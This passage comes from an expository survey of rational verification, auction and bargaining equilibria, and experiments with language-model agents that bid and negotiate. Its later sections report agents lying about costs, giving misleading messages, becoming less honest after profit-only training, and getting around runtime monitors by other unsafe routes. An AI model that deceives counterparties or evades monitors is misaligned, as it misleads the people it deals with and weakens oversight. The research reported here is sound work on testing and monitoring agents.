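Brice repairs this by checking the property against responses that are as rational as possible. The analyst allows each agent to miss out on a gain of up to ε and finds the smallest ε for which suitable responses exist. The property must then hold for all responses within that tolerance. In the example, the smallest ε is 1. If both agents always stop when they can, the first gets 1 and could get 2 by waiting, while the second could not do better. Leader still earns 0, so the claim is now false.

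The repair makes the check harder. A binary search finds the smallest ε, solving an NP-complete problem at each step, and solving one more such problem then decides whether the claim holds. The number of steps is polynomial, and Brice proves that the repaired problem is complete for the class of problems solvable in this way.

Among the cases in the complexity table, the repair is needed only for subgame-perfect responses when agents want the highest long-run average. In the others, a rational response to a finite-state program always exists. If Leader has unlimited memory, a rational response may also not exist when agents discount later gains. For example, Leader can reward another agent for acting eventually but as late as possible, so the agent could always do better by picking a later date.

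The repaired check can also become very strict. In the matching game, if winning is worth 1, the smallest ε is 1 and all four combinations of moves are within it. The property must then hold in every possible outcome, as in ordinary model checking.

### Which equilibria should count

Whether a property holds in every equilibrium depends on which equilibria the analyst accepts. In the second-price auction with values 3 and 2, bidding 1 is never better for either bidder than bidding their true value, and it is sometimes worse. Excluding equilibria that contain a bid of 1 leaves four: (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3). The price is at least 2 in all four, so the claim that failed before now holds. Requiring subgame perfection would not have helped, because the bidders move only once and cannot threaten later moves.

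Other definitions of equilibrium protect against groups. Brice proposes the strong secure equilibrium, in which no coalition can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. It is meant for protocols between parties who trust neither each other nor an intermediary. For example, three people may exchange items indefinitely, with each acting as go-between for the other two. A go-between who helps one of them cheat the other gains nothing and loses future exchanges with the victim.

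Truthful bidding in the second-price auction fails this test. It is a dominant strategy, so a bidder never gains by changing its own bid, but a rival can still reduce that bidder's gain without reducing its own. When the bids are 3 and 2, for example, B can raise its bid to 3 and still earn 0. A wins the tie but pays 3 instead of 2, so its gain falls from 1 to 0. Of the seven equilibria, only (2, 3) and (3, 3) pass, because both bidders already earn 0 in them.

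Checking for strong secure equilibria is harder than checking for Nash equilibria. Brice studies the problem of deciding whether a strong secure equilibrium with given payoffs exists. This problem is PSPACE-complete when agents want certain events, ranked by priority, to keep happening. It is EXPTIME-complete when a separate automaton describes each agent's goal.

When outcomes depend on chance, analysts usually assume that agents maximize their average payoff. Brice compares receiving 1 euro for certain with a lottery that loses 100 euros with probability 99/100 and wins 10,000 euros otherwise. Both are worth 1 euro on average, but many people would refuse the lottery. In a risk-sensitive equilibrium, each agent maximizes a measure that reflects its attitude to risk.

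Bids that are in equilibrium when bidders maximize their average earnings may not be when bidders care only about the worst case. In the earlier first-price auction, where each bidder values the good at 0 or 4 with equal probability, a high-value bidder who bids 1 earns 2.25 on average but may lose a tie and earn nothing, while bidding 2 earns 2 for certain. A bidder who cares only about the worst case would bid 2, so the original equilibrium no longer holds.

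The problem also becomes easier when agents consider only extreme outcomes. With average payoffs, no algorithm can always decide whether a game with chance has an equilibrium in which each agent's payoff lies in a given range. The problem is NP-complete if each agent considers either only its worst possible result or only its best, and it can be solved in polynomial time if all of them consider only the best.

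### Tools and blockchain protocols

EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, answers all three questions of rational verification: whether a Nash equilibrium exists, whether a property holds in some equilibrium, and whether it holds in every equilibrium. The user provides a model of the system, a temporal formula for each agent's goal and a formula for the property (*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, 2020). EVE can also produce the agents' strategies. PRISM-games, a model checker for games with chance, can look for an equilibrium with the highest total expected payoff. A good result shows what the agents could achieve together, but worse equilibria may also exist.

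CheckMate, which Brugger, Kovács and colleagues (2023) present in *CheckMate*, analyses blockchain protocols. It models a protocol as a finite tree of moves that the players make in turn, knowing all earlier moves. The user marks the path that honest players would follow, and CheckMate tests three properties:

- Weak immunity: an honest player never loses money, whatever the others do.
- Collusion resilience: no group can increase its members' total payoff by deviating.
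- Practicality: honest behaviour can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The payoffs can be symbols instead of numbers, so one proof covers every possible account balance. CheckMate turns each property into a formula of linear arithmetic and passes it to an automatic solver. If a property fails, CheckMate lists the attacks and, where possible, the weakest conditions on the amounts that would prevent them.

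Brugger and colleagues applied CheckMate to the Lightning Network, which carries Bitcoin payments through channels between pairs of users. If one user claims too much of the money in a channel when it closes, the other can prove the fraud and take the cheat's entire balance, minus a transaction fee. A simplified model of this procedure has 12 joint strategies. The full model has about 16 trillion, and CheckMate can analyse it because its solver doesn't need to list them.

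CheckMate also found the Wormhole attack, a known attack on the network's payment routing. In the simplified model, a payment passes through three intermediaries, and each earns a fee f if all are honest. The third can instead send the secret that unlocks the payment directly to the first, bypassing the second. The two colluders then earn 3f together instead of 2f, minus a negligible cost for the delay, because they take the fee that the second intermediary should have received.

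Under the same definitions, truthful bidding in a second-price auction is an equilibrium and never loses the bidder money, but it is not collusion resilient if the seller counts as a player. For example, if bidder A values the item at 3 and bidder B values it at 2, they earn 1 in total when both bid truthfully and 2 when B bids 1 instead, so they gain as a group by deviating.

### Agents that play no equilibrium

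A deployed agent may not follow any equilibrium strategy. Its program may contain mistakes, or its developer may have tuned it against rivals that have since changed. Even perfectly rational agents can fail to reach an equilibrium if they expect different ones. In the second-price auction, A may expect the equilibrium (1, 3) and bid 1, while B expects (2, 1) and also bids 1. Each bid is a best response to what the bidder expects, but (1, 1) is not an equilibrium.

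One reply is that equilibrium is a benchmark for incentives rather than a forecast of behavior. If a desirable result is not an equilibrium, at least one owner has a reason to reprogram its agent, so the result may not last. No owner can gain by changing its agent alone when an undesirable result is an equilibrium. This is a good reason to use rational verification when designing rules, but a weaker reason to use it to predict what particular agents will do, since that depends on their programs. Modeling the known programs as written and assuming only that the other agents are rational reduces this problem but does not remove it.

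Analysts can also measure how far agents are from equilibrium. Adalat and colleagues use exploitability, the most that any single agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. They train agents in eight games whose transition probabilities are unknown, then search for better responses to the trained strategies. Finding one proves that an agent could do better, but the search is limited and can miss better responses that exist.

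Whether an exploitability counts as small also depends on the amounts at stake. In the second-price auction with values 3 and 2, no bidder can gain more than 1 by changing its bid in any of the nine possible rounds, so an analyst who accepts an exploitability of 1 would count all nine as close enough to equilibrium.

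## Proving things about bargaining strategies

In the alternating-offers protocol, one agent proposes a deal, and the other either accepts it, which ends the talks, or rejects it and makes a counteroffer. A buyer and seller haggling over a bicycle follow this protocol if both can name prices.

### Dividing a pie

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) worked out how two rational agents divide a pie of size 1 under this protocol. The agents know each other's preferences and can bargain forever, but they lose something by delaying. In one version, each round of delay multiplies the value of any share by d, which is between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, getting the whole pie in the next round is worth the same as getting 0.9 of it now.

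Suppose that whoever proposes can always keep a share x.

1. An agent that rejects an offer becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth dx now.
2. It therefore accepts any offer of at least dx.
3. The current proposer offers exactly dx and keeps 1 − dx.
4. Every proposer faces the same situation, so x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d).

With a discount factor of d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526, the other agent gets 0.474, and they agree at once. No other division is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any such equilibrium and m the smallest. The other agent accepts anything above dM, so m is at least 1 − dM. It rejects anything below dm, so M is at most 1 − dm. So M − m ≤ d(M − m), which is possible only if M = m. Nash equilibrium alone would allow any division, because an agent could threaten to reject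 everything below some share.

If the agents differ in patience, the first proposer gets a share of (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is its own discount factor and d₂ is the other agent's. An agent with a factor of 0.9 that opens against one with 0.8 gets 0.714. If the less patient agent opens instead, it gets 0.357.

The result depends heavily on details of the model. If each agent pays a fixed cost per round instead of discounting, Rubinstein shows that a first proposer with the lower cost gets the entire pie, however small the difference. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, have the agents play another game in every round that ends without a deal, and show that there can then be several equilibria, some with delayed agreement.

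Model checking requires a finite model, so the number of rounds and the list of possible offers must both be limited, and both limits affect the equilibria. With d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.462 of the pie if the limit is 20 rounds and 0.584 if it is 21, because whoever makes the last offer can demand everything. Restricting the offers can create many equilibria. Suppose the pie is ten indivisible coins and agent 1 always insists on nine. Agent 2 accepts the remaining coin, because if it refused it would get one coin a round later, worth 0.9 now. If agent 2 offers only eight, agent 1 rejects, because nine coins a round later are worth 8.1 now. The same reasoning supports every split from 1–9 to 9–1. With 100 coins, equilibria in which each agent always makes the same offer give the first proposer between 50 and 55 coins.

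### What there is to prove

People who verify bargaining agents usually want one of four properties:

- **The talks end.** The bare protocol doesn't guarantee this. As Ballarini, Fisher and Wooldridge (2005), in *Automated Game Analysis via Probabilistic Model Checking*, point out, the agents can keep rejecting each other's offers for ever. A deadline solves the problem.
- **No agent accepts less than its fallback**, meaning what it would get without a deal. An analyst can check this from one agent's program and its owner's fallback.
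- **The agreement is efficient.** No other deal would be better for one agent without being worse for the other. Checking this requires both agents' preferences.
- **No strategy change pays.** In other words, the agents' strategies form an equilibrium.

Some work examines only the protocol, without considering the agents' interests. Podorozhny, Khurshid and colleagues (2006), in *Verification of Cooperative Multi-Agent Negotiation with Alloy Analyzer*, described negotiating agents in Alloy, a relational modelling language, and automatically checked how they coordinate and what happens to the data they share. The developers of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, present a case study of protocols for signing contracts. One property in the study is timeliness, meaning that no participant is left waiting to learn whether the exchange of commitments succeeded.

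### Haggling as a Markov chain

Ballarini, Fisher and Wooldridge used PRISM to study two agents that haggle over a price and concede as time passes. Their concession rule, as *Uncertain Agent Verification through Probabilistic Model-Checking* gives it, sets the buyer's offer in round t to

min + (t/T)^(1/β) × (max − min)

Here min is the buyer's opening offer, max is the most it will pay, T is the deadline and β controls how quickly it raises its offer. If offers range from 0 to 1,100 and the deadline is round 20, a buyer with β = 0.2 offers (10/20)⁵ × 1,100 ≈ 34 in round 10.

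| β | Offer in round 10 | Style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34 | holds out until the deadline is near ("Boulware") |
| 1 | 550 | concedes steadily |
| 5 | 958 | concedes early ("Conceder") |

The seller follows the same rule in reverse, lowering its price from 1,100 to its limit of 100. An agent accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as the one it would make next. If both concede steadily and the buyer opens, they agree in round 10, when the buyer offers 550, because the seller would ask for 550 in round 11.

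The model then makes acceptance probabilistic, because an agent may accept a less attractive offer or hold out for a better one. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Games of Imperfect Information* (2005), a seller whose lowest acceptable price is r accepts an offer x above r with probability 1 − r/x. The seller therefore accepts an offer 500 above its limit with a probability of about 5% if r is 10,000, but about 33% if r is 1,000. The paper acknowledges that the results depend on the price range. The buyer's acceptance rule also uses the seller's limit, which a real buyer wouldn't know. The paper calls this unrealistic but argues that it doesn't matter for demonstrating the method.

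*Alternating Offers Protocol*, a page on the PRISM website, gives the code. There is one module for the buyer and one for the seller, and each keeps track of its latest offer, the round and whether the agents have agreed. PRISM's variables hold only whole numbers from a finite range, so two straight segments replace each concession curve. Both strategies are fixed, so every position leads to the next with known probabilities. Such a model is called a Markov chain. The main formula is

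P=? [ true U (agreement ∧ price = x) ]

This formula gives the probability that the agents eventually agree on price x. Evaluating it for every x produces the whole distribution of prices, and a similar formula with time in place of price shows how long agreement takes. The probabilities for all prices add up to the chance that the agents reach any deal. In the 2005 model this chance is 1 because the model assumes that the buyer's limit is always above the seller's and that the first agent to reach its deadline accepts the latest offer.

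The table shows average prices on a scale where the seller's limit is close to 0 and the buyer's is 1,000.

| Buyer raises its offer by | Seller lowers its price by | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 498 |
| 50 | 50 | 499 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 50 | 10 | 692 |
| 100 | 10 | 804 |

Conceding more slowly than the other side gets a better price. A seller facing a buyer that moves in steps of 100 gets 804 on average with steps of 10 and 500 with steps of 100. But if both slow down to steps of 10, the price returns to the middle and the deal may take up to ten times as many rounds. The comparison covers only price, so it doesn't show that slow concession is best for agents that lose by waiting. It also isn't an equilibrium analysis, which the 2005 paper names as the first priority for future work.

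*Uncertain Agent Verification through Probabilistic Model-Checking* reports the same five averages for a different acceptance rule. With its settings, a seller would accept an offer of 11 about 40% of the time, which would pull the average for steps of 10 far below 498. The averages fit the 2005 rule much better and probably come from it. The later paper also varies how readily the agents accept. An agent that is more reluctant to accept poor offers gets a better price on average but takes slightly longer to reach a deal.

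### Six strategies from a competition

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), programs bargain in pairs over several issues at once, with private preferences and three minutes per session. In some scenarios, deals lose value over time. The program with the highest average score wins. If people could copy any program, they might not choose the winner, because the best choice depends on which programs the others use.

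Song, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Improved EGT-based robustness analysis of negotiation strategies in multiagent systems*, studied this question for the top six strategies from the 2010–2012 competitions. Their starting point is a table of the average score of each strategy against each of the six. They then built a model of how agents switch:

1. A position records how many agents use each strategy. Which agent uses which doesn't matter, so with ten agents there are 3,003 positions instead of about 60 million.
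2. From each position, any one agent may switch to the strategy that would give it the highest average score against the others' current strategies.
3. A position that no agent wants to leave is an empirical equilibrium. A model checker finds it as a deadlock, a position with no way out.
4. A group of positions among which agents keep switching without ever leaving the group is a best-reply cycle.

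The checker also counts the positions from which agents can reach each equilibrium or cycle by switching strategies. Song and colleagues call a strategy robust if it appears in an equilibrium or cycle reachable from a large share of positions.

With two agents there is no equilibrium. The cycle involves three strategies, and the table shows each row strategy's score against each column strategy.

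| | AgentLG | CUHKAgent | IAMhaggler2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLG | 0.5675 | 0.6638 | 0.7870 |
| CUHKAgent | 0.5515 | 0.5971 | 0.8261 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.5946 | 0.4704 | 0.7149 |

Suppose one agent uses AgentLG and the other uses CUHKAgent. The second agent switches to IAMhaggler2011, the best reply to AgentLG. The first then switches to CUHKAgent, the best reply to IAMhaggler2011. The second then switches to AgentLG, the best reply to CUHKAgent, which returns the agents to the original pair of strategies with their roles exchanged. All 21 positions can lead into this cycle.

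With six agents there is again no equilibrium, only a larger cycle of 15 positions. With ten agents there is exactly one equilibrium, in which three agents use a strategy called Gahboninho and seven use AgentLG. Every position can lead to it. With twenty agents, six use Gahboninho and fourteen use AgentLG in equilibrium. AgentLG is among the most robust strategies in every case, while IAMhaggler2011 falls from joint first place with two agents to last with ten. CUHKAgent has the highest plain average against the six strategies, 0.657 compared with AgentLG's 0.646, but it isn't part of the equilibrium for ten or twenty agents.

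These proofs are about a table of scores measured in simulated negotiations, using the competition's own scenarios. The checker never examined the programs' code. Small errors in the scores could change the result. In the ten-agent equilibrium, an AgentLG user averages 0.6147 and would average 0.6142 with CUHKAgent. If CUHKAgent's score against Gahboninho were 0.742 instead of 0.7397, switching would raise the user's average and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Adding a seventh strategy or a new version of AgentLG could also break the equilibrium.

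### Why bargaining is harder than a sealed auction

In a second-price auction, a bidder can ignore what its rivals know, because its true value is always among its best bids. A bargaining agent has no strategy that is always among its best, because how far it should hold out depends on the other side's fallback, which the other side has good reason to hide. Private information also grows with the number of items being negotiated. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) models two agents negotiating over two assets, where each agent's type has three dimensions.

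The number of possible offers is another obstacle. Song and colleagues describe the sale of a company in which the parties negotiate the price, patents, stock, employment contracts and legal liability. With ten options for each, there are 100,000 possible offers in every round. An agent that bargains in free text, as language models do, has no fixed list of offers.

Better rules cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller with a single indivisible good and one buyer, under these conditions:

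- Each knows its own value for the good but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can lie anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both agents are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies when a buyer and a seller each privately know their own value for a good, and those values are drawn independently from overlapping intervals with positive density. Unless an outsider contributes money, no mechanism can be Bayesian incentive compatible, give every type of each agent a non-negative expected gain, and produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the good more. Strategy-proofness is stricter than Bayesian incentive compatibility, so no strategy-proof mechanism can meet the other two conditions either. The theorem also covers haggling, because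 any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent mechanism in which both agents truthfully report their values.

Under the VCG mechanism, if the seller values a bicycle at 120 euros and the buyer values it at 200, the buyer pays 120 and the seller receives 200. Truthful reports remain best for both, but someone else has to supply the other 80 euros. If both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6, equal to the entire expected gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

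Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales have to fail. In one bargaining game, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average. When their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If s is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the seller asks for 0.517 and the buyer offers 0.483, so they don't trade. They trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. This equilibrium captures 84% of the possible gains on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no voluntary, unsubsidized bargaining game can do better in equilibrium with these values.

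A fixed price is much easier to verify. If a third party sets the price and the agents trade only if both agree, answering honestly is a dominant strategy for each. With uniform values and a price of 0.5, this captures 75% of the possible gains from trade. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that at most half the gains are lost whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's. A designer may reasonably accept a somewhat less efficient rule because it is simple to certify.

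The theorem's conditions also show when efficient trade is possible. If the buyer's highest possible value is below the seller's lowest, the efficient outcome is no trade. If the seller's highest possible value is below the buyer's lowest, they can trade efficiently at any fixed price between the two. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give an example in which each agent owns half of the good and values are uniformly distributed. The agent that reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of the value it reported, which is efficient and gives neither agent a reason to lie if the other is honest. With many buyers and sellers, trade can come close to full efficiency, according to results collected in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*.

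The condition about intervals needs care in model checking, which works with finite lists of types. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller values the good at 1 or 4 and the buyer at 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. Selling at a price of 2 if both agree is voluntary, truthful and efficient, and a checker would correctly confirm all three properties. If the values can lie anywhere between these extremes, the same rule is no longer efficient, because a seller with value 2.2 refuses to sell at 2, even to a buyer who would pay 2.8.

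## Whether language-model agents behave as truthful rules assume

A proof that an auction is strategy-proof doesn't show that the agents in it will bid truthfully. Language models now bid and bargain for people, and only experiments can show how these models behave under such rules.

### Three meanings of truthfulness

"Truthful" can describe rules that make reporting one's true value the best strategy, an agent that bids its true value, or an agent that sends honest messages. Each can hold without the other two. In the table, the agent values the good at 90.

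| Auction | What the agent does | Strategy-proof rules? | Truthful bid? | Honest messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | tells rivals it will bid 50, then bids 80 | yes | no | no |
| First-price | tells rivals it will bid 50, then bids 90 | no | yes | no |
| First-price | tells rivals it will bid 70, then bids 70 | no | no | yes |

Honest messages don't have to reveal everything. A buyer can honestly refuse to name its limit, but naming a false limit is dishonest.

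### Auction rules written as constraints on messages

The Agent2Agent (A2A) message protocol doesn't define valid bids or offers. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) added definitions by writing the rules of two mechanisms as constraints on A2A messages.

In bargaining, an agent may send an offer, an acceptance or a rejection that ends the talks. Each offer must carry the next turn number, and nobody may change the deadline. In the sealed-bid auction, only the auctioneer may see a bid before the close. Each bidder also sends a code that prevents it from changing its bid later. The winner pays the second-highest bid.

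A checking program sits between the agents. If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender. If a message is legal but suspicious, such as an offer worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, the program forwards it with a note.

Even short specifications can contain mistakes. In the bargaining rules, each offer states the share of each item that the sender wants, and the shares the two agents last requested for any item must not total more than 100%. Read literally, this rule forbids haggling, because if one agent asks for 70% of an item and the other counters by asking for 60%, the checker should reject the counteroffer.

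In the bargaining experiment, two agents divide 100 units of item A and 100 units of item B. In the basic version, one agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each gets all of the item it prefers, their total value is 400. Splitting both items equally gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout.

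| Model | Condition | Trials with a deal | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | rules, no checker | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | rules and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | rules, no checker | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
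| Llama 4 Scout | rules and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The 90% figure is probably too low. The researchers read the three conversations counted as failures and found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed.

Llama 3.1 8B did little better than an equal split in any condition, but the checker cut the variance of its results by about 70%. For Llama 4 Scout, the variance fell by about 23%, which could easily be chance with 30 trials, and average efficiency did not improve.

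The auction had three bidders with values such as 40, 65 and 90. The bidder who valued the good most won it in all 60 trials. The winning bid equaled the bidder's true value in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B, whose bids ranged from 75 to 100.

The auction results alone would not have revealed the difference, because any bid from 75 to 100 wins at the same price when rivals bid 65 or less. But against a rival bidding 80, a bid of 75 would lose a good worth 90, and against a rival bidding 95, a bid of 100 would win it at a loss of 5. The checker was active in every auction trial and allowed these bids because they broke no rule.

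A third experiment failed. Three agents, each with its own private costs, had to divide five tasks among themselves, and all had to accept the same complete assignment within six rounds. They succeeded in 1 of 24 trials, with an efficiency of 52.2%. The researchers ran out of computing quota before testing the other two conditions. They also found that their code gave the agents the same strict message format in every condition, so the planned comparison would not have worked. Without transcripts, they could only guess why the agents failed.

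One model that misstates its value is enough to show that strategy-proof rules don't make every agent truthful, but the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is among stronger models. Both models belong to the Llama family, ran on one company's servers and played only against copies of themselves. Even 30 truthful bids out of 30 are statistically consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%, and all of Llama 4 Scout's winning bids came from bidders whose value was 90.

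### Stronger models in auctions

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested more models over a range of values. Each second-price auction had three bidders, each with a random value from 0 to 49 dollars. The study also included a version in which the price rises in steps and bidders decide at each price whether to stay or leave. The table shows how far, on average, the four older models in the main study bid from their true values.

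| Model | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The models wrote a short plan before each bid. The most common plan in the sealed auction was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense under the first-price rule but not under the second-price rule.

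The rising price makes the best strategy easier to recognise. Suppose a bidder values the good at 30 and the price has reached 20. Leaving now earns 0, and staying until 30 earns at least 0, so the bidder can ignore its rivals. In the sealed auction, a bid of 30 may earn nothing and a bid of 20 may earn a lot, depending on what the rivals bid. The bidder has to compare the two bids under each possible set of rival bids to see that 30 is never worse. Economists call a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, wherever an agent could depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

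Newer models did much better. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their exact value. Claude Sonnet 5 did too, until the researchers reworded the rule without changing the auction, describing the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Its average error then rose to 8.70 dollars. In 145 plans, mostly written in response to this wording, it worked out the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, which is two thirds of the value when there are three bidders. The rewording also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error from 0.12 to 2.24 dollars, but it did not affect the two GPT-5 models. A test of truthful bidding is therefore evidence about how a model bids when given a particular description of the rules.

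A model's explanation is not a reliable test of whether it understands the auction. When Zhu and colleagues told the older models that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, their average error fell from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars, but none of the 600 plans repeated the point. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, with no detectable improvement in the bids.

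Models may also bid untruthfully because the rules reward it. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of the two prices if the bid at least matches the asking price. If a buyer values the good at 30 and the seller asks for 10, the buyer pays 20 by bidding 30 but only 15 by bidding 20.

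Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact numbers. For Grok 4.7, the figure fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. With exact numbers, sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine of them, so many profitable trades failed. This suggests that accurate bids in a second-price auction come from working out what is most profitable under that rule rather than from a general habit of bidding truthfully.

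### Bargaining and honest messages

Erdogan and colleagues also had the models bargain over a single good, with a limit of two, four or six messages. The last message can only accept or reject, so the agent that opens also makes the last possible offer. If both sides know the buyer's value and the seller's cost, and delay does not reduce either side's payoff, the opener should get almost all the gains from trade in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever the limit.

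With two messages, the models came close to the equilibrium. GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gains when they opened and 0.4% when they responded. With six messages, the results depended on the model. GPT-6 Sol's balance score went from one typical of a 98–2 split to one typical of a 71–29 split, which is far from the equilibrium. Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% of the gains when they opened. An analyst who assumes equilibrium play would therefore predict some of these agents well and others badly.

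Agents that bargain in words can also make false claims. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that a price of 25 was below its cost. The seller's private notes show that it had calculated a profit of 2.6 at that price. In its own notes, the buyer treated the claim as evidence of a higher cost. The seller then rejected 26, which would have earned it 3.6, and the talks ended without a deal.

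*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured honesty more systematically. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, with 80 negotiations over cheap goods for each model in each condition. In every round, both agents named a price and sent a message. Another language model then rated the messages on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant fully helpful, even against the agent's own interest.

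When one agent knew both sides' limits and the other knew only its own, the better-informed agent's average rating was between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models. A second judge model gave similar rankings but different absolute scores, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Overall, agents did not gain by misleading the other side. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and only the seller knew both limits, the buyer got 70% of the gains. The less-informed agents opened with more extreme offers, and the better-informed ones conceded more.

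Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding only its financial gain, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. After one of the training methods, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers were losing money. Training an agent for profit in this way may weaken any earlier evidence that its messages are honest.

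Owners may find it hard to judge from one set of deals how well their agent bargained. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a market in which Claude agents negotiated 186 real sales worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also mixed models in two of the four runs, giving each participant a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. People with the stronger model got objectively better results.

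### What can be checked about such an agent

A runtime monitor inspects each message or bid before it takes effect, as Albayaydh and Zhao's checker does. It can support the claim that an agent makes no illegal moves. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing rules on language-model agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

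The behavior a monitor can detect also depends on the information it has. An auctioneer's monitor cannot determine from a bid of 75 whether the bidder's value is 75 or 90, but a monitor with access to the owner's limit can block harmful deals. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 270 negotiations, and in 11 of them it had recommended rejecting the price in its notes. A safeguard with access to the true values blocked all 13 attempts, which supports the claim that an agent with such a safeguard never accepts less than its fallback. The same information could expose the false statement about the seller's cost, but a misleading remark that is technically true would be harder to catch.

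A monitor that knows the owner's exact value can enforce truthful bidding, but it could then submit the bid itself, without a language model. A language model is useful when the owner has only described what they want and that description has to be turned into a number. Comparing bids with that number doesn't show whether it matches the owner's actual value.

**Restricted menus.** A designer can give the agent a menu of only legal moves instead of blocking illegal ones. If the menu in a second-price auction contains no bid above the bidder's value, the bidder can never lose money, because the price is never higher than its bid. The bidder can still bid below its value, so the menu doesn't guarantee truthful bidding.

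A model checker can analyse such an agent by allowing it every permitted move. In the small second-price auction where A values the good at 3 and B values it at 2, the restriction leaves six pairs of bids. The checker would confirm that the price never exceeds 2. It would reject the claim that A always wins, because A may bid 1 while B bids 2.

Stronger claims become provable if the model writes a complete finite-state plan in advance and a simple program carries it out. In the small auction, comparing each of the plan's three bids with the corresponding value shows whether the agent is truthful. For longer games with a finite list of offers, existing tools can check whether several agents' plans form an equilibrium. However, fixing the plan in advance makes the agent less flexible. For example, a plan for buying a bicycle cannot respond to a remark about worn brakes unless the model anticipated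 it when writing the plan. The proof also no longer applies if the model can override the plan.

The model can also remain an unpredictable component inside a larger program. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) describes each step of an agent's workflow by what must be true before it and what should be true afterwards. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything later steps need. On software and paper-reading tasks, workflows that passed this check did 11.94% better on average than those that failed.

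The check assumes that the model can produce a suitable result if a step's starting conditions hold, but the model may still fail to do so. The system therefore also examines actual runs, using Lean, ordinary programs and, for conditions stated only in words, another language model.

Some claims about a bidding agent can be proved without assuming anything about its model. Suppose the model reads the owner's instructions and produces a number, and ordinary code submits that number as the bid after lowering it to the owner's limit if it is higher. One can then prove that the agent never bids above the limit, whatever the model does. To prove that the agent bids truthfully, one must also assume that the model's number is the owner's true value. Only tests can support that assumption, and Claude Sonnet 5's errors after the rewording show that a model can pass such tests and still fail when the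 same auction is described differently.

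## What non-collusion could mean

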